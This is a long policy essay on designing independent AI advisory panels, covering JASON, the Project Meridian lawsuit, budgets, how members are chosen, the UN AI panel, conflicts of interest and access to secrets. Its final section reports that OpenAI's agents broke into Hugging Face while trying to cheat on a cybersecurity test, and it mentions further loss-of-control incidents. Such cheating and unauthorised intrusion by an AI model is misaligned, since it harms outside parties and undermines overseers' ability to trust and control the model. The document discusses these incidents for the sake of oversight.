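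Having several clients saved JASON, but it took more luck than the arrangement seemed to require. The NNSA happened to have studies in progress and enough money to take over the whole group at short notice, which the Census Bureau probably could not have done. The founders of an AI panel could copy the task orders and reduce the risk by having two agencies sign separate umbrella agreements that expire in different years. If one agency withdrew, the others could place their orders through the second agreement the same week.

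### Project Meridian

MITRE is also the contractor for Project Meridian, a Pentagon study of future warfare whose legal status is in dispute. Hegseth commissioned it on 30 September 2026 to identify the weapons and technologies the military will need over the next ten to twenty years, with a deadline of 28 January 2027. Elon Musk of SpaceX, Palmer Luckey, co-founder of the weapons maker Anduril, and Newt Gingrich, a former Speaker of the House, lead the study under Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. According to The Dispute Index's *Project Meridian lawsuit* (2026), a MITRE-operated centre manages the study and will write the final report. El Cronista (2026) reports that the plan is for a public report of up to 30 pages with classified annexes.

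Meridian is temporary, so it is not a standing body, but the case against it concerns when a contractor's experts become a federal advisory committee. Anyone who wants to run an AI panel through a non-profit will face that question.

Public Citizen, the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), and Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington (CREW) sued the department, Hegseth and Michael on 2 November. They argue that Meridian is a committee under FACA because the department's leaders created it, direct it and brought in advisers from outside the government. If they are right, the department has ignored most of the Act. MeriTalk's *Watchdogs Sue Pentagon to Halt Project Meridian Until Legal Compliance* (2026) reports their allegations that the department filed no charter, published no records or notices of meetings, and did not announce the panel in the Federal Register, the government's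 official gazette. They also allege that the panel met in private at least twice and that the department gave no written reasons for this.

The plaintiffs also object to the membership. *Pentagon Sued Over Its Project Meridian Advisory Committee* (Obis, 2026) reports that 19 of the 21 members work in the private sector. SpaceX has received more than $8 billion in defence contracts in 2026, and Anduril has secured about $25 billion. The plaintiffs add that Hegseth's memorandum contains no rules on conflicts of interest. Shortly before the suit, POGO, which employs a defence budget specialist, asked for a seat on the panel and got no answer. That may help it in court, since it can now claim that the department excluded a relevant point of view.

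They have asked the court to set aside Hegseth's memorandum and stop the panel's work until it complies with the Act. They also want the records released and the Pentagon barred from using any advice the panel produces in the meantime.

The Pentagon does not comment on pending litigation, but in October a spokesperson told NPR that MITRE is responsible for the analysis and recommendations and will apply safeguards against conflicts of interest (WXXI News, *Elon Musk and Palmer Luckey's new Pentagon roles raise ethics worries*, 2026). By this account, a contractor is consulting Musk and the others. Scott Amey, POGO's general counsel, replied that the department is trying to pass the project off as something like a contractor's service, which is not how the memorandum describes the committee's work.

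When several groups sued under FACA in 2025 over the Department of Government Efficiency, Musk's cost-cutting effort, government lawyers argued that FACA gives private parties no right to sue. They also argued that the plaintiffs had not described a committee with a fixed membership that gave advice as a group, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Public Citizen, Inc. v. Trump*. The groups suing over Meridian also rely on the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law under which courts review agency actions, perhaps to answer the first argument.

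On the second, Meridian looks more like a committee than the Pentagon's statement suggests. It has named leaders and a list of members, and the Pentagon released a photograph of what it called the first meeting of the full board. MITRE's announcement is more ambiguous. It said the outside experts would "meet regularly to inform the development of strategic recommendations", so they meet as a group, but a court could read this to mean that the recommendations are MITRE's.

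As of late November, Judge Amy Berman Jackson had ruled only on records and had not decided whether FACA applies. On 16 November the plaintiffs asked for an early judgment and an injunction to preserve the project's papers. A week later she ordered the Pentagon to keep them, including emails, text messages, drafts and meeting notes. The order also covers MITRE's files. IBTimes UK's *Judge Calls Elon Musk and Pete Hegseth's Pentagon Panel 'Entirely Opaque'* (2026) reports that the department had already promised to keep relevant records. Jackson was not satisfied, partly because nobody had shown the court MITRE's rules on keeping documents. According to Defense Daily's *Project Meridian Activities 'Have Been Entirely Opaque,' Judge Says*, she thought the department was asking for trust without verification. She denied the injunction as moot because her order already protected the papers.

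The suit does not pause the study, and Hegseth may well have the report before the court rules on the main question. EPIC also won its case against the AI commission only after the commission had done much of its work. FACA is therefore a weak restraint on a panel that finishes in four months. It matters more to a standing body, which would still be meeting when the court ruled and might then have to release years of records.

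Advisers who work under contract also face different ethics rules. Federal criminal law forbids executive branch employees to take part in decisions that affect their own finances, but it does not cover contractors, as Richard Painter, a White House ethics lawyer under George W. Bush, told NPR. The Pentagon has not disclosed whether Musk and Luckey are employees or contractors. One former Pentagon official was less worried, because recommending a kind of weapon is not the same as writing the requirement for it and then bidding. The distinction is fair, but a panel that advises the military on which technologies it needs still has some influence over later requirements.

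If the plaintiffs win, departments will find it harder to choose a group of outside advisers and then call their advice a contractor's product. JASON would probably face less legal risk than Meridian because its scientists choose one another and write their own reports. An AI panel set up under a contract would also face less risk if its members did the same, and it could adopt its own conflict-of-interest rules where criminal law does not apply.

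### Who should pay

A panel that depends on one agency is the simplest to run. The Army Science Board costs about $3.3 million a year and the Air Force Scientific Advisory Board about $3.9 million, according to PRIA's summaries of official notices, *Army Science Board Gets Another Spin on the Advisory Carousel* (2026) and *Department of War Renews Air Force Brain Trust for Tech Advice* (2026). These sums are trivial for an armed service, so a board is more likely to lose its funding because someone senior is tired of its advice than because of its cost. Members know this and may soften a report without being asked.

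When several agencies each pay for their own studies, an unwelcome report puts only one source of income at risk. POGO counted about 40 JASON members producing 12 to 15 reports a year in 2019, which at $7 million a year comes to roughly half a million dollars a report. Smaller jobs could cost much less. Peter Zimmerman, a former arms-control official at the State Department, said he had once hired the group for $20,000 to review a proposed bomb. But a panel funded this way studies what its customers ask about, so it won't examine whether developers' safety tests are any good unless an agency wants to know. Customers also prefer to pay for reports and leave the shared costs to someone else, and Congress had to cover those costs for JASON.

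A direct appropriation would pay for both. It would protect the panel from the departments whose programmes it criticises, but it would give legislators the same hold over the panel that a secretary has over a departmental board. Legislators usually approve funding one year at a time, and a small advisory body is easy to cut. Approving several years' funding at once would help, provided that later legislators did not take it back.

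Wallsten wants an endowment that the donor cannot revoke, so that the donor has no further influence on the research. He also wants the institution to be independent of any university, because Oxford University closed its Future of Humanity Institute in 2024 and he thinks university centres are vulnerable to their hosts' internal politics. An endowment is the best protection against retaliation, but it is expensive. If a fund can safely spend 4% a year, an institution that costs $12 million a year needs $300 million. Many of the people who could give that much to AI research have made money from AI or hope to, so the founders would have to worry about the donor's choice of first trustees instead of later threats. An endowment also doesn't ensure that governments will use the institution's work, since officials can easily ignore a report they neither asked for nor paid for.

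The last possibility is a levy on AI developers, whose work creates the need for the advice. A levy of $12 million would cost six companies $2 million each, a small sum compared with the cost of developing a frontier model. Wallsten warns that industry-funded bodies gravitate toward consensus. This is a strong objection to voluntary contributions, since a company can stop paying after a harsh report, but a weaker one to a compulsory levy. The few wealthy companies paying the levy would still have strong reason to lobby over the rate and how the money may be spent. Legislators could limit this by fixing the rate for several years and having the treasury collect the money, so that the panel does not bill the companies it writes about. Foreign governments might still see the panel as representing the industry.

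A combination of funding sources seems better than any single one. A levy or a multi-year appropriation could pay for staff and premises, and agencies could buy studies through task orders. The panel should also keep a reserve. In 2019, JASON waited about four weeks for the NNSA's promise of a contract and until June for the contract itself. A reserve of $3.5 million, or half a year's costs, would have covered the gap.

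### A budget for forty members

Suppose an AI panel has 40 members who each work 30 days a year, roughly enough for a summer session and a few short meetings. At $1,200 a day, their fees total $1.44 million a year, or $36,000 a member. The other sums in the table are also assumptions, chosen to show how the items compare in size.

| Item | Assumption | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Members' fees | 40 members, 30 days, $1,200 a day | $1.44 million |
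| Travel and lodging | 40 members, 30 days, $400 a day | $0.48 million |
| Staff | 12 people at $250,000 each, with benefits | $3.00 million |
| Secure space | Rooms and systems fit for classified files and trade secrets | $1.00 million |
| Computing | 64 rented AI chips, running all year at $3 an hour each | $1.68 million |
| Use of commercial models | Ordinary paid access for members and staff | $0.40 million |
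| Total | | $8.00 million |

The total is close to what JASON cost in 2019, without adjusting for seven years of inflation, and about twice what the Army or the Air Force spends on its board. Those boards can presumably borrow offices and cleared staff from their service, and a new AI panel might avoid most of the $1 million cost of secure space by doing the same. But it would then work on its client's premises, and companies might hesitate to send their secrets there.

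Members' fees are only 18% of the total, so there is little reason to save money on them. The panel would still cost $6.56 million if members served without pay, as those of the Defense Science Board normally did, and $9.44 million if their daily rate doubled. A fee makes it easier for a junior academic to give up a month, although $1,200 a day will do little to attract a senior researcher at an AI company.

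Computing could change the budget far more. Sixty-four chips are enough to check some published experiments and to examine many of the models whose developers publish the weights (the learned numbers that determine a model's behaviour), but far too few to train anything like a frontier model. If the panel rented 1,024 chips at the same price to run its own large evaluations, they would cost about $27 million a year. Evaluation would then be the panel's main work, and advice would be secondary. Having a government testing centre or a developer run the experiments that members design would be cheaper, but the members would then depend on someone else's machines.

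Wallsten's institution would cost more than the panel in the table and lack most of its equipment. He proposes about fourteen resident scholars on roughly $12 million a year, or $857,000 per scholar with all other costs included. If they work 220 days a year, that buys 3,080 days of experts' time at about $3,900 a day. The panel gets 1,200 days at about $6,700, although its staff would also do some of the research. Full-time scholars are better value for sustained work, but the panel can use people who would not leave a laboratory or a professorship to join an institute.

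The two would also answer different questions. Wallsten's model is the RAND Corporation, whose strategists and their associates took about fifteen years to develop ideas such as deterrence and second-strike capability. He expects his scholars to need a decade or more to develop comparable ideas for AI, and he says he does not want another government advisory committee. The scholars would study companies, governments and their incentives, so he thinks they need no access to proprietary models or training data.

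He is probably right about formal models of competition between developers. He is less clearly right about two other products he lists, assessments of whether companies' safety frameworks really constrain them and incident analyses that establish shared facts. Scholars could do part of that work from public documents, but they would need a company's internal records to find out whether it had overridden its own safety rules or what its staff knew before an accident, even if they never used the model.

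## Choosing the members

A panel's founders can let members choose their successors, let the client appoint members, or let states nominate and elect them. Whoever chooses the members can influence the panel's advice without editing its reports. In late 2001, a Pentagon agency tried to add three people of its choosing to JASON, and the group gave up nearly half its income rather than accept them.

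### Members who choose one another

JASON started as a circle of friends. According to Palladium's *When Elite Physicists Advised Washington* (2022), the founders listed the people they most wanted to work with and invited them to a presentation in Washington. About 80% of them joined, and all were high-level physicists. Seven of the first members, roughly a third, later won Nobel Prizes.

JASON's own management has issued the invitations ever since. Finkbeiner explains in *JASON past, present, and future* (2011) that members can stay as long as they like unless the management asks them to leave. Gerald Joyce, the biochemist who was about to become JASON's head, had been a member for 14 years, still less than the median. Long service gives sponsors a kind of institutional memory. It also makes it easier for members to be blunt. Sponsors gave Finkbeiner a hypothetical example in which an agency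 director wants a technology that turns out not to work. His own advisory board is too polite to reject it and recommends more research, so he takes it to JASON, whose members don't need his goodwill to keep their seats.

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had funded much of JASON's work since 1960. According to Physics Today's *JASON Courts New Sponsor after DARPA Cancels Contract* (2002), the agency later insisted that the group admit two Silicon Valley executives and an engineer. JASON's members decided that the three fell short of the group's standards. DARPA pointed out that it supplied nearly half of JASON's budget and that other agencies paid JASON through its contract. JASON still refused to admit the three, and DARPA cancelled the contract.

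The DARPA contract was worth $1.5 million a year. The Nautilus Institute puts other agencies' contributions at $2.25 million, which would make DARPA's share 40%. The other 60% depended on the same channel, so losing it would have cut off that money too.

A DARPA spokesperson said that JASON was too focused on physics and could not adjust to the world after the Cold War. Roy Schwitters, a physicist and JASON member, called this "nonsense", since the group had already recruited biologists, chemists, computer scientists and engineers. Several members suspected that DARPA wanted some control over JASON's agenda. The agency declined to discuss the membership dispute, and neither Physics Today nor Finkbeiner named the candidates, so it is hard to say whether JASON was defending its standards or its habits. Three newcomers could hardly have controlled a group of 40 or 50, but accepting them would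 have made it hard for JASON to refuse later candidates.

Representative Rush Holt of New Jersey then defended JASON in a letter of 26 March 2002 to senior members of the House's defence committees, reproduced in AIP's *Rep. Holt Expresses Concern Over DOD Decision to Disband JASON* (2002). He argued that letting the Pentagon choose members "would compromise the objectivity and independence of the group's advice", and warned that JASON needed a decision by 1 April to hold its spring meeting. Inside the Pentagon, the defence secretary's office asked the research directorate, which ranked just above DARPA, whether JASON was worth keeping, and the directorate thought it was.

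Physics Today's *JASON Back in Business with New Defense Contract* (2002) reported that JASON's contract with a Pentagon directorate, signed on 10 May, was worth $3.3 million and ran until the end of the year. Steven Koonin, JASON's chairman, had expected somewhat less than $1.5 million from the directorate itself, so the total probably included money from other agencies. JASON began the summer with about 15 studies and without having accepted any members it did not want. Nine years later, Finkbeiner thought its position seemed secure, but the same part of the Pentagon let the arrangement lapse in 2019.

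JASON was able to refuse DARPA's offer because several agencies wanted its work and someone senior to DARPA was willing to step in. Most panels have neither advantage. Even if a charter lets members choose their successors, a client that provides all their funding can still make them an offer like DARPA's.

Self-selection also kept many people out. JASON first invited a woman, the astrophysicist Claire Max, in 1983, 23 years after its founding. By 2011 women made up 10% of the group, or three or four people. The six-week summer session may partly explain the low numbers, since Finkbeiner describes the sacrifices members make in research, career and family life to attend, but it can't explain why JASON invited no women for 23 years.

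JASON was also slow to admit people from other fields. It began adding non-physicists in the 1970s, "after some acrimony", once DARPA had moved into materials and computer science. When biologists joined in the 1990s, JASON ran training sessions in which physicists learned to sequence DNA. Half the members were still physicists in 2011. DARPA's complaint therefore had some merit, even if its three candidates were a poor remedy.

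Every member of JASON in 2002 was a tenured professor at a major research university, according to Physics Today. A self-selecting AI panel could easily end up the same way, with machine-learning professors in place of physicists. Choosing only tenured professors would exclude most of the people who have trained a frontier model, because they work for companies. It would also favour people who publish over security engineers, who know how an attacker might steal a model but often can't publish what they know.

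### Appointment by the client

A client that appoints its own advisers gets people whose judgment it already respects, and it can add a new specialty as soon as it needs one. Finkbeiner gives two examples of small academic groups that work this way, the Information Science and Technology group in the United States and the Blackett Group in Britain. Their sponsors created them and help choose the members, who typically leave after a few years. That turnover would suit AI better than JASON's open-ended membership, because someone who stopped doing research in 2021 has missed most of what a panel would now need to understand.

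The client may pick people who will agree with it or who want to sell it something. Finkbeiner writes that the Pentagon's appointed science advisers often come from the defence industry, and most members of Project Meridian work in the private sector. A defence department has good reasons to ask weapons makers what they can build, but less reason to expect them to say when a weapon isn't worth buying.

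Yet some of the least accommodating advice in this history, against the hydrogen bomb and against Nixon's missile defence, came from people whom a president had appointed. In Nixon's case, this was probably partly because members' terms were staggered and he had been in office for only two months, so his predecessor must have appointed most of them. Staggered terms are an easy way to guard against a panel of loyalists, provided that the client can't abolish the panel. Nixon eventually abolished his, and when Hegseth merged two boards in 2026, his department had every seat on the new one to fill.

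### Nomination and a vote of states

Governments took several attempts to agree on how to choose the members of the UN's scientific panel on AI. A March 2025 draft proposed an expert committee of 20, appointed by the secretary-general, and an advisory committee of 40, elected by the General Assembly. By May the plan was for a single panel of 40. According to CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*, a different committee of 20 would have appointed the panel. States would have nominated and elected half of that committee, and the secretary-general would have picked the other half.

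According to Oweke's *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, developing countries wanted more involvement in nominating experts to the panel, while richer countries fervently opposed any channel for government influence. Oweke had represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, so he knew the talks well but had been on one side of them.

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*, adopted without a vote on 26 August 2025, sets out a compromise. The secretary-general holds an open call and recommends 40 people, and the Assembly appoints them for three years. He has to weigh expertise, range of disciplines, and regional and gender balance. States' nominations receive "due consideration", which commits him to very little. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff can't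 serve.

The call ran from 25 September to 31 October. The United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates* asked for an application form and a CV of at most three pages. The post is unpaid. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*, so about one in 65 got a seat. Candidates had to disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that might affect their impartiality, and members must keep their disclosures up to date.

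Three UN bodies reviewed the applications: the telecommunications agency ITU, UNESCO and the UN's digital technology office. Secretary-General António Guterres called the review independent in the United Nations' *Newly Appointed Panel on Artificial Intelligence Will Provide Rigorous, Independent, Scientific Insight*, but did not explain what the reviewers did with the disclosures or whether any interest would have disqualified a candidate. The digital office, which helped select the members, also coordinates the panel's secretariat.

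The Assembly appointed all 40 members on 12 February 2026, in a recorded vote requested by the United States. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, 117 states voted in favour, the United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 of the 193 member states had no recorded position.

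The American delegate objected to the panel "as currently constituted", but she mostly disputed the UN's right to have one at all. She called the panel and the associated Global Dialogue a "significant overreach" and urged the UN to return to its core missions. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 developing countries and China, regretted that anyone had called a vote.

Ukraine's delegate supported the panel but had "serious reservations" about the expert nominated by Russia, who he said managed a leading state-owned bank. The United Nations' *Panel Members* identifies the Russian member as Andrei Neznamov, a managing director at Sberbank who also chairs Russia's national commission on AI ethics. The Assembly voted on the whole list at once, so Ukraine could not oppose Neznamov without opposing the other 39 members, and it abstained. Voting on a whole list gives the panel a mandate from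 many governments, but it is useless for checking an individual's conflicts of interest.

The UN panel was far more varied in its first year than JASON was after half a century. It has 19 women and 21 men, from all five of the UN's regions and from countries as small as Cabo Verde and Saint Kitts and Nevis. The usual worry is that diplomats sacrifice expertise for balance when they choose such lists. American and Chinese institutions produced most of the notable models of 2025, but the nationality limit allows the two countries together at most four of the 40 seats.

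The loss is smaller than that comparison suggests, because nationality is a poor guide to where people work. At least eight members hold posts at American universities, and six of them sit on the panel as nationals of other countries, including Senegal, Iran and Latvia. A bigger gap is that none of the published biographies lists a current job at OpenAI or Anthropic. The European Commission (2025) sensibly softened such quotas for its own AI panel. It wants one to three nationals of each member state, but only where a qualified candidate exists and the panel can still cover the fields it needs.

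### A stricter design from Oxford

While governments were negotiating, *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, by the political scientists Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), proposed separating jobs that the final resolution combined. The General Assembly would elect a council of 40 member states. The secretary-general would propose 15 to 20 experts for a committee beneath the council, and the council would approve them. Four working groups, each with another 15 to 20 specialists, would supply most of the material. Regional balance would matter across the four groups together, so no single group would have to represent every region.

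The expert committee would exclude anyone who currently works for a government or company or receives significant consulting fees from one. Each working group could include up to three people with ties to industry or civil society. That allows at most 12 such people out of 60 to 80, none of whom would write the final report. A separate industry council would comment on drafts and could add footnotes by unanimous agreement.

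By Oweke's count, four of the actual panel's 40 members have their main jobs at big American technology companies. They are Girmaw Abebe Tadesse of Microsoft, Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind, Maximilian Nickel of Meta and Silvio Savarese of Salesforce, who is also a professor at Stanford. The Oxford rule would have kept all four off the expert committee, along with Neznamov and Qinghua Lu, who works on AI safety for CSIRO, Australia's national research agency. Excluding Lu seems too strict, since a government scientist has little obvious reason to favor either Google or the Australian cabinet.

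But Morse and her colleagues would have given governments more power over the text. A two-thirds majority of the state council could have rewritten passages of the annual report, and any member state could have added a dissenting footnote. They accepted this because they thought governments would pay more attention to a report they had approved. By contrast, the UN panel's findings need no approval from the UN, and people on company payrolls can help write them.

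That trade-off is defensible if the panel handles its members' conflicts of interest well, but the resolution sets no rules for doing so. Oweke notes that governments could not agree on detailed rules and left the panel to write its own. On the day the members were appointed, Britain's delegate asked them to agree on how they would handle evidence and disagreement, and to publish the procedure.

In July, five researchers at Umeå University complained that the panel's first report contained no declarations of members' interests (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026, *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*). They added that the omission was not evidence of capture. They were not against having a panel, since Dignum had sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating it.

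### Experts with a stake in the companies

In AI, the people with conflicts of interest are often the ones who know most. Someone who spent last year training a frontier model or trying to break its safeguards knows things that haven't been published, and probably also holds shares in the company. Academics are less independent than they look because industry funds much of AI research, as Oweke points out. A professor who has never worked for a developer may still rely on one for computing time or for her students' jobs.

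Shares are a more serious problem than salaries. One report is unlikely to change an employee's pay, but it might change the value of the company. Suppose a member owns $2 million of a developer's shares and the panel is considering advice that would reduce their value by 5%. She would lose $100,000, nearly three times the $36,000 annual fee in the budget above. She may still give honest advice, but the public cannot tell whether she has. The InterAcademy Partnership's *IAP Policy on Conflicts of Interest* warns that allegations of a conflict of interest can undermine a report however competent the panel was.

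Some people in the AI industry have argued for including its experts. Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues (2023), in *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)*, called for a body that would draw on the private sector as well as universities, governments and civil society, while staying free of commercial bias. It would also respect companies' intellectual property, so that they felt comfortable sharing detailed information. The seven signatories included Mustafa Suleyman and Dario Amodei, who were both running AI companies at the time. They had an interest in industry being included, but they could still be right that it has the relevant expertise.

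Excluding company staff is the easiest rule to enforce and explain. The European Commission chose it for its AI panel, whose members must be independent of every AI provider. A panel without company staff can still interview them, but it may not know what to ask. The rule also creates borderline cases. The Oxford proposal would have admitted former employees, some of whom still own shares in the companies they left.

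Recusal, in which a member with a conflict sits out part of the work, suits narrow questions. If a panel is reviewing Google's safety tests, the member from Google can sit out the review. The panel would still have to decide whether the member from Meta should take part, since that member might welcome a harsh verdict on a rival. Recusal hardly works when the question is whether every developer should submit to outside testing. Everyone with a stake in any developer would have to leave, and the panel would lose the expertise it recruited them for when that expertise was most useful.

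Selling the shares would remove a member's financial stake without losing their knowledge. This works best for people who have left the industry, because current employees usually keep receiving new shares. But owners of shares in a private company often can't sell when they want to, and someone who expects the shares to triple is unlikely to give up that gain for 30 days' work a year. A panel that required members to sell might end up with former employees who had already sold, or who had left too early to own much.

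Disclosure excludes nobody and costs almost nothing, so panels tend to start with it. Tucker and colleagues compare three organisations that differ considerably in how much they show the public. The European Medicines Agency puts each expert's declaration in a searchable public database, and the World Health Organization discloses interests ahead of meetings and reports. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change keeps individual declarations confidential but has a standing committee to review them. The UN's AI panel collects declarations, but as of July it had neither published them nor explained who reviewed them. Tucker and colleagues want it to publish them in full and set up a committee that can order members to step aside. The committee is probably the more useful of the two proposals, because publishing a conflict of interest without acting on it only helps the panel's critics.

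Industry experts can also take part without a vote. The Oxford proposal does this through an industry council, and American drug committees do it through a non-voting industry representative. The panel can then question someone who knows the product, and no one can claim that a company decided the outcome. However, a company's representative will probably say what the company wants said, and someone who is persuasive and better informed than everyone else in the room may sway the decision without a vote.

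### Evidence from drug committees

The best evidence on whether financial ties affect advisers comes from medicine. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts to vote on questions about new drugs and publishes the votes. In *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (2014), the health policy researcher Genevieve Pham-Kanter matched those votes with members' reported financial interests. Her data covered 15,739 votes by 1,379 people on 1,168 questions, at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. She used a regression model to compare members who had ties to the drug's maker with those who had no ties to any company the decision might affect.

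Members with ties only to the drug's maker had odds of voting in the maker's favour about 1.5 times those of members with no ties. Members with ties to both the maker and its competitors did not differ measurably from those with no ties. The largest effect was among members who had served on an advisory board only for the maker, whose odds were almost five times as high. If a member with no ties had an even chance of supporting the drug, a member with ties only to the maker would have a chance of about 60%, and one who had advised only the maker would have a chance of about 83%.

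Pham-Kanter couldn't assign financial ties at random, so she could not show that the money changed anyone's mind. Companies may invite doctors onto their advisory boards because those doctors already like their drugs. Biased votes also don't necessarily produce bad decisions. A 2006 study by Peter Lurie and colleagues found a weak relationship between some types of conflict of interest and voting, but removing the conflicted members would not have changed the overall result of any meeting in the study.

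The finding about exclusive ties probably carries over to AI, at least for questions about one developer's model. If a panel is judging whether Anthropic's safety tests are sound, a researcher who has advised only Anthropic should be a greater concern than one who has worked with five developers. It is much less clear that ties to several companies are harmless when the panel advises on rules for the whole industry. In a drug review, a competitor may gain when the committee rejects a product, so a member with ties to both companies can have conflicting interests. If all AI developers would prefer weaker rules, consulting contracts with five of them would all give a member an interest in weaker rules.

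Ties in AI can also be stronger than the ones Pham-Kanter measured. The FDA screens its voting members for conflicts before each meeting, and industry representatives don't vote. Her results therefore provide little evidence about members like the four on the UN panel who work full time for technology companies.

AI panels also don't usually vote. They write reports, and a member can influence a report in ways no voting record would show, such as softening a sentence or persuading colleagues to leave a subject out. The UN panel's preliminary report notes only that "no member endorses every point", as Tucker and colleagues observe, without indicating who disagreed or about what. Even if the panel published every member's declaration, nobody could repeat Pham-Kanter's analysis for it.

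## Getting access to secret information and keeping the right to publish

An AI panel would want to see both government and company secrets, and it would have to get them in different ways. To read a classified file, a member needs a clearance and a "need to know", which means an official agrees that the member's work requires that file. A clearance does not give access to trade secrets, which a company discloses voluntarily or because a contract or law requires it to.

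JASON therefore had an easier task than an AI panel will have, because its members could use their clearances on studies for different agencies. An AI panel would have to negotiate terms with each developer separately, and the terms that OpenAI and Anthropic gave outside evaluators in the autumn of 2026 differ considerably.

### What JASON gained from clearances, and what it gave up

About half of JASON's work is classified, so its members can examine science that journals can't send out for review. Researchers who measure how a warhead's plutonium ages can't show their data to most of the physicists who might find a mistake in it. A professor who has a security clearance but doesn't work for a weapons laboratory can read the data and tell the government if the laboratories have made an error.

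In exchange, the agency that pays for a report controls who reads it and can shelve a report it dislikes. This control extends to unclassified reports. In 2019 DARPA denied an appeal from someone who had requested *Counterspace*, an unclassified 2016 JASON report, under the Freedom of Information Act. According to Aftergood's *Congress Members Speak Up for JASONs* (2019), DARPA said the report was deliberative material, meaning internal advice that officials weigh before a decision, and contained information under arms export controls.

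### The plutonium summary of 2026

A more important case concerned the plutonium cores of American warheads, known as pits. A pit is a sphere or shell that conventional explosives compress to start the nuclear chain reaction (Federation of American Scientists, *Jason Releases Summary of Long-awaited Plutonium Aging Report*). Plutonium's radioactive decay slowly damages the metal. If the pits were wearing out, the United States would need new ones soon.

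The NNSA, which maintains the warheads, has been preparing to make pits. In its letter forwarding JASON's *Pit Aging* (2019), the agency said it planned to make at least 80 a year during 2030, at two sites. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NNSA Fully Redacts Vital Documents on Nuclear Weapon Cores* (2026), the programme will cost many billions of dollars, and the agency often cites ageing to justify it.

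JASON had studied plutonium pits in 2006 and 2019, and the public could read unclassified summaries of both studies. The NNSA willingly publicized the 2006 result. The Los Alamos Study Group's *JASON Defense Advisory Panel Reports and Plutonium Pit Aging Documents* lists an agency press release, dated one day after JASON's report, announcing that degradation would not affect the weapons' reliability soon.

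Congress then ordered JASON to report again. The unclassified summary of the new study, *Plutonium Aging* (2026), is dated 25 March and is two pages long. The cover limits distribution to the NNSA and its contractors because the summary concerns "critical technology".

The Union of Concerned Scientists and Nuclear Watch New Mexico, a campaign group in Santa Fe, requested the JASON summary under the Freedom of Information Act. On 15 July the Union published the copy the NNSA had sent. The agency had blanked out every finding and recommendation but left the title, the date, the distribution notice and MITRE's address. It cited the Act's fifth exemption, which protects internal deliberations. Dylan Spaulding, a senior scientist at the Union, asked whether the agency was suppressing analysis that ran counter to its programme.

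Three weeks later the NNSA relented, but it still withheld the full report. SRS Watch, a group that monitors a nuclear weapons site in South Carolina, dates the agency's new response to 7 August. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *NNSA Releases New Plutonium Life Study* (2026) announced the released text three days later.

JASON found that the plutonium in the stockpile appears to be ageing slowly, and that the degradation seen so far does not cast doubt on how the weapons perform now. Tests before 2010 showed no degradation that mattered to performance, but later tests showed some effects, so the NNSA began a ten-year research plan in 2021. JASON reviewed the first half of the plan and expected the second half to produce updated assessments by the 2030 fiscal year, if the NNSA funded the work properly and gave it priority. It also warned that some statistical analyses of old data were "multivariate,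 difficult, and risky" and needed rigorous outside review before anyone based a major decision on them.

These findings weakened the argument that ageing makes new pits urgent, and they appeared while the NNSA was asking Congress for money to produce the pits. In the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Unredacted Congressional Study Undermines NNSA Rationale for Nuclear Core Production* (2026), Spaulding concluded that ageing poses no risk to the existing stockpile and that the new pits are really for new warheads. The Union opposes the programme. JASON was more cautious, vouching for the weapons' present performance but leaving the question of how long they would last to future experiments. The Arms Control Association's *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are ‘Aging Slowly’* notes that JASON also encouraged the NNSA to establish production capabilities in case ageing caused problems later. A member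 of Congress could have used the summary to defend building a production line, but would have had trouble using it to defend rushing the work.

Members of Congress had presumably seen the study they ordered, but independent scientists could not help them interpret it until August, 135 days after the date on the summary. The agency released the findings 23 days after redacting them, so it can hardly have believed they were dangerous.

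The requesters relied on a law that applies to federal agencies but not to companies. Nobody could use it to obtain a report that OpenAI or Anthropic had redacted in the same way.

### What an AI panel would need to see

A company's internal evaluations, the tests it runs on its own models, are the easiest secrets to get access to. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, have voluntary agreements with leading developers to test models. A panel advising either government could ask for the institute's results, if the agreements allowed it to share them. But neither institute can make a developer hand over a test it wants to withhold. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) repeats an earlier study's warning that an evaluator is "reviewing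 assertions with a stamp on them" if it sees only what the developer chooses to show.

A panel would also need records of what went wrong. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI invited two non-profits to investigate: METR, which evaluates frontier models, and Redwood Research. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, the on-site work was planned for two days but took six, spread over three visits. The investigators received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they pointed out gaps in the data.

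They handed much of the analysis to AI agents because there was so much material, though they admitted that the agents have "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) takes this as a sign that the study was incomplete. The criticism is fair, but no small team could have read everything in six days, and few outsiders have seen so much of a company's records after an accident. More seriously, the company decides which accidents outsiders can investigate. When California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November, he called the Hugging Face attack just one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A court may eventually compel OpenAI to produce records of the others, but an advisory panel can't plan its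 work around lawsuits.

Unreleased models are harder for a panel to get access to, and they probably matter more than released ones. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) argues that the most advanced systems will first exist inside the companies that build them, and that companies may never release some of them. External evaluators have mostly tested the finished version of a model shortly before its release. The evaluation group Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face attack in July, because the problem arose much earlier in development. If a panel saw only finished models, its advice would probably be out of date by the time it reported.

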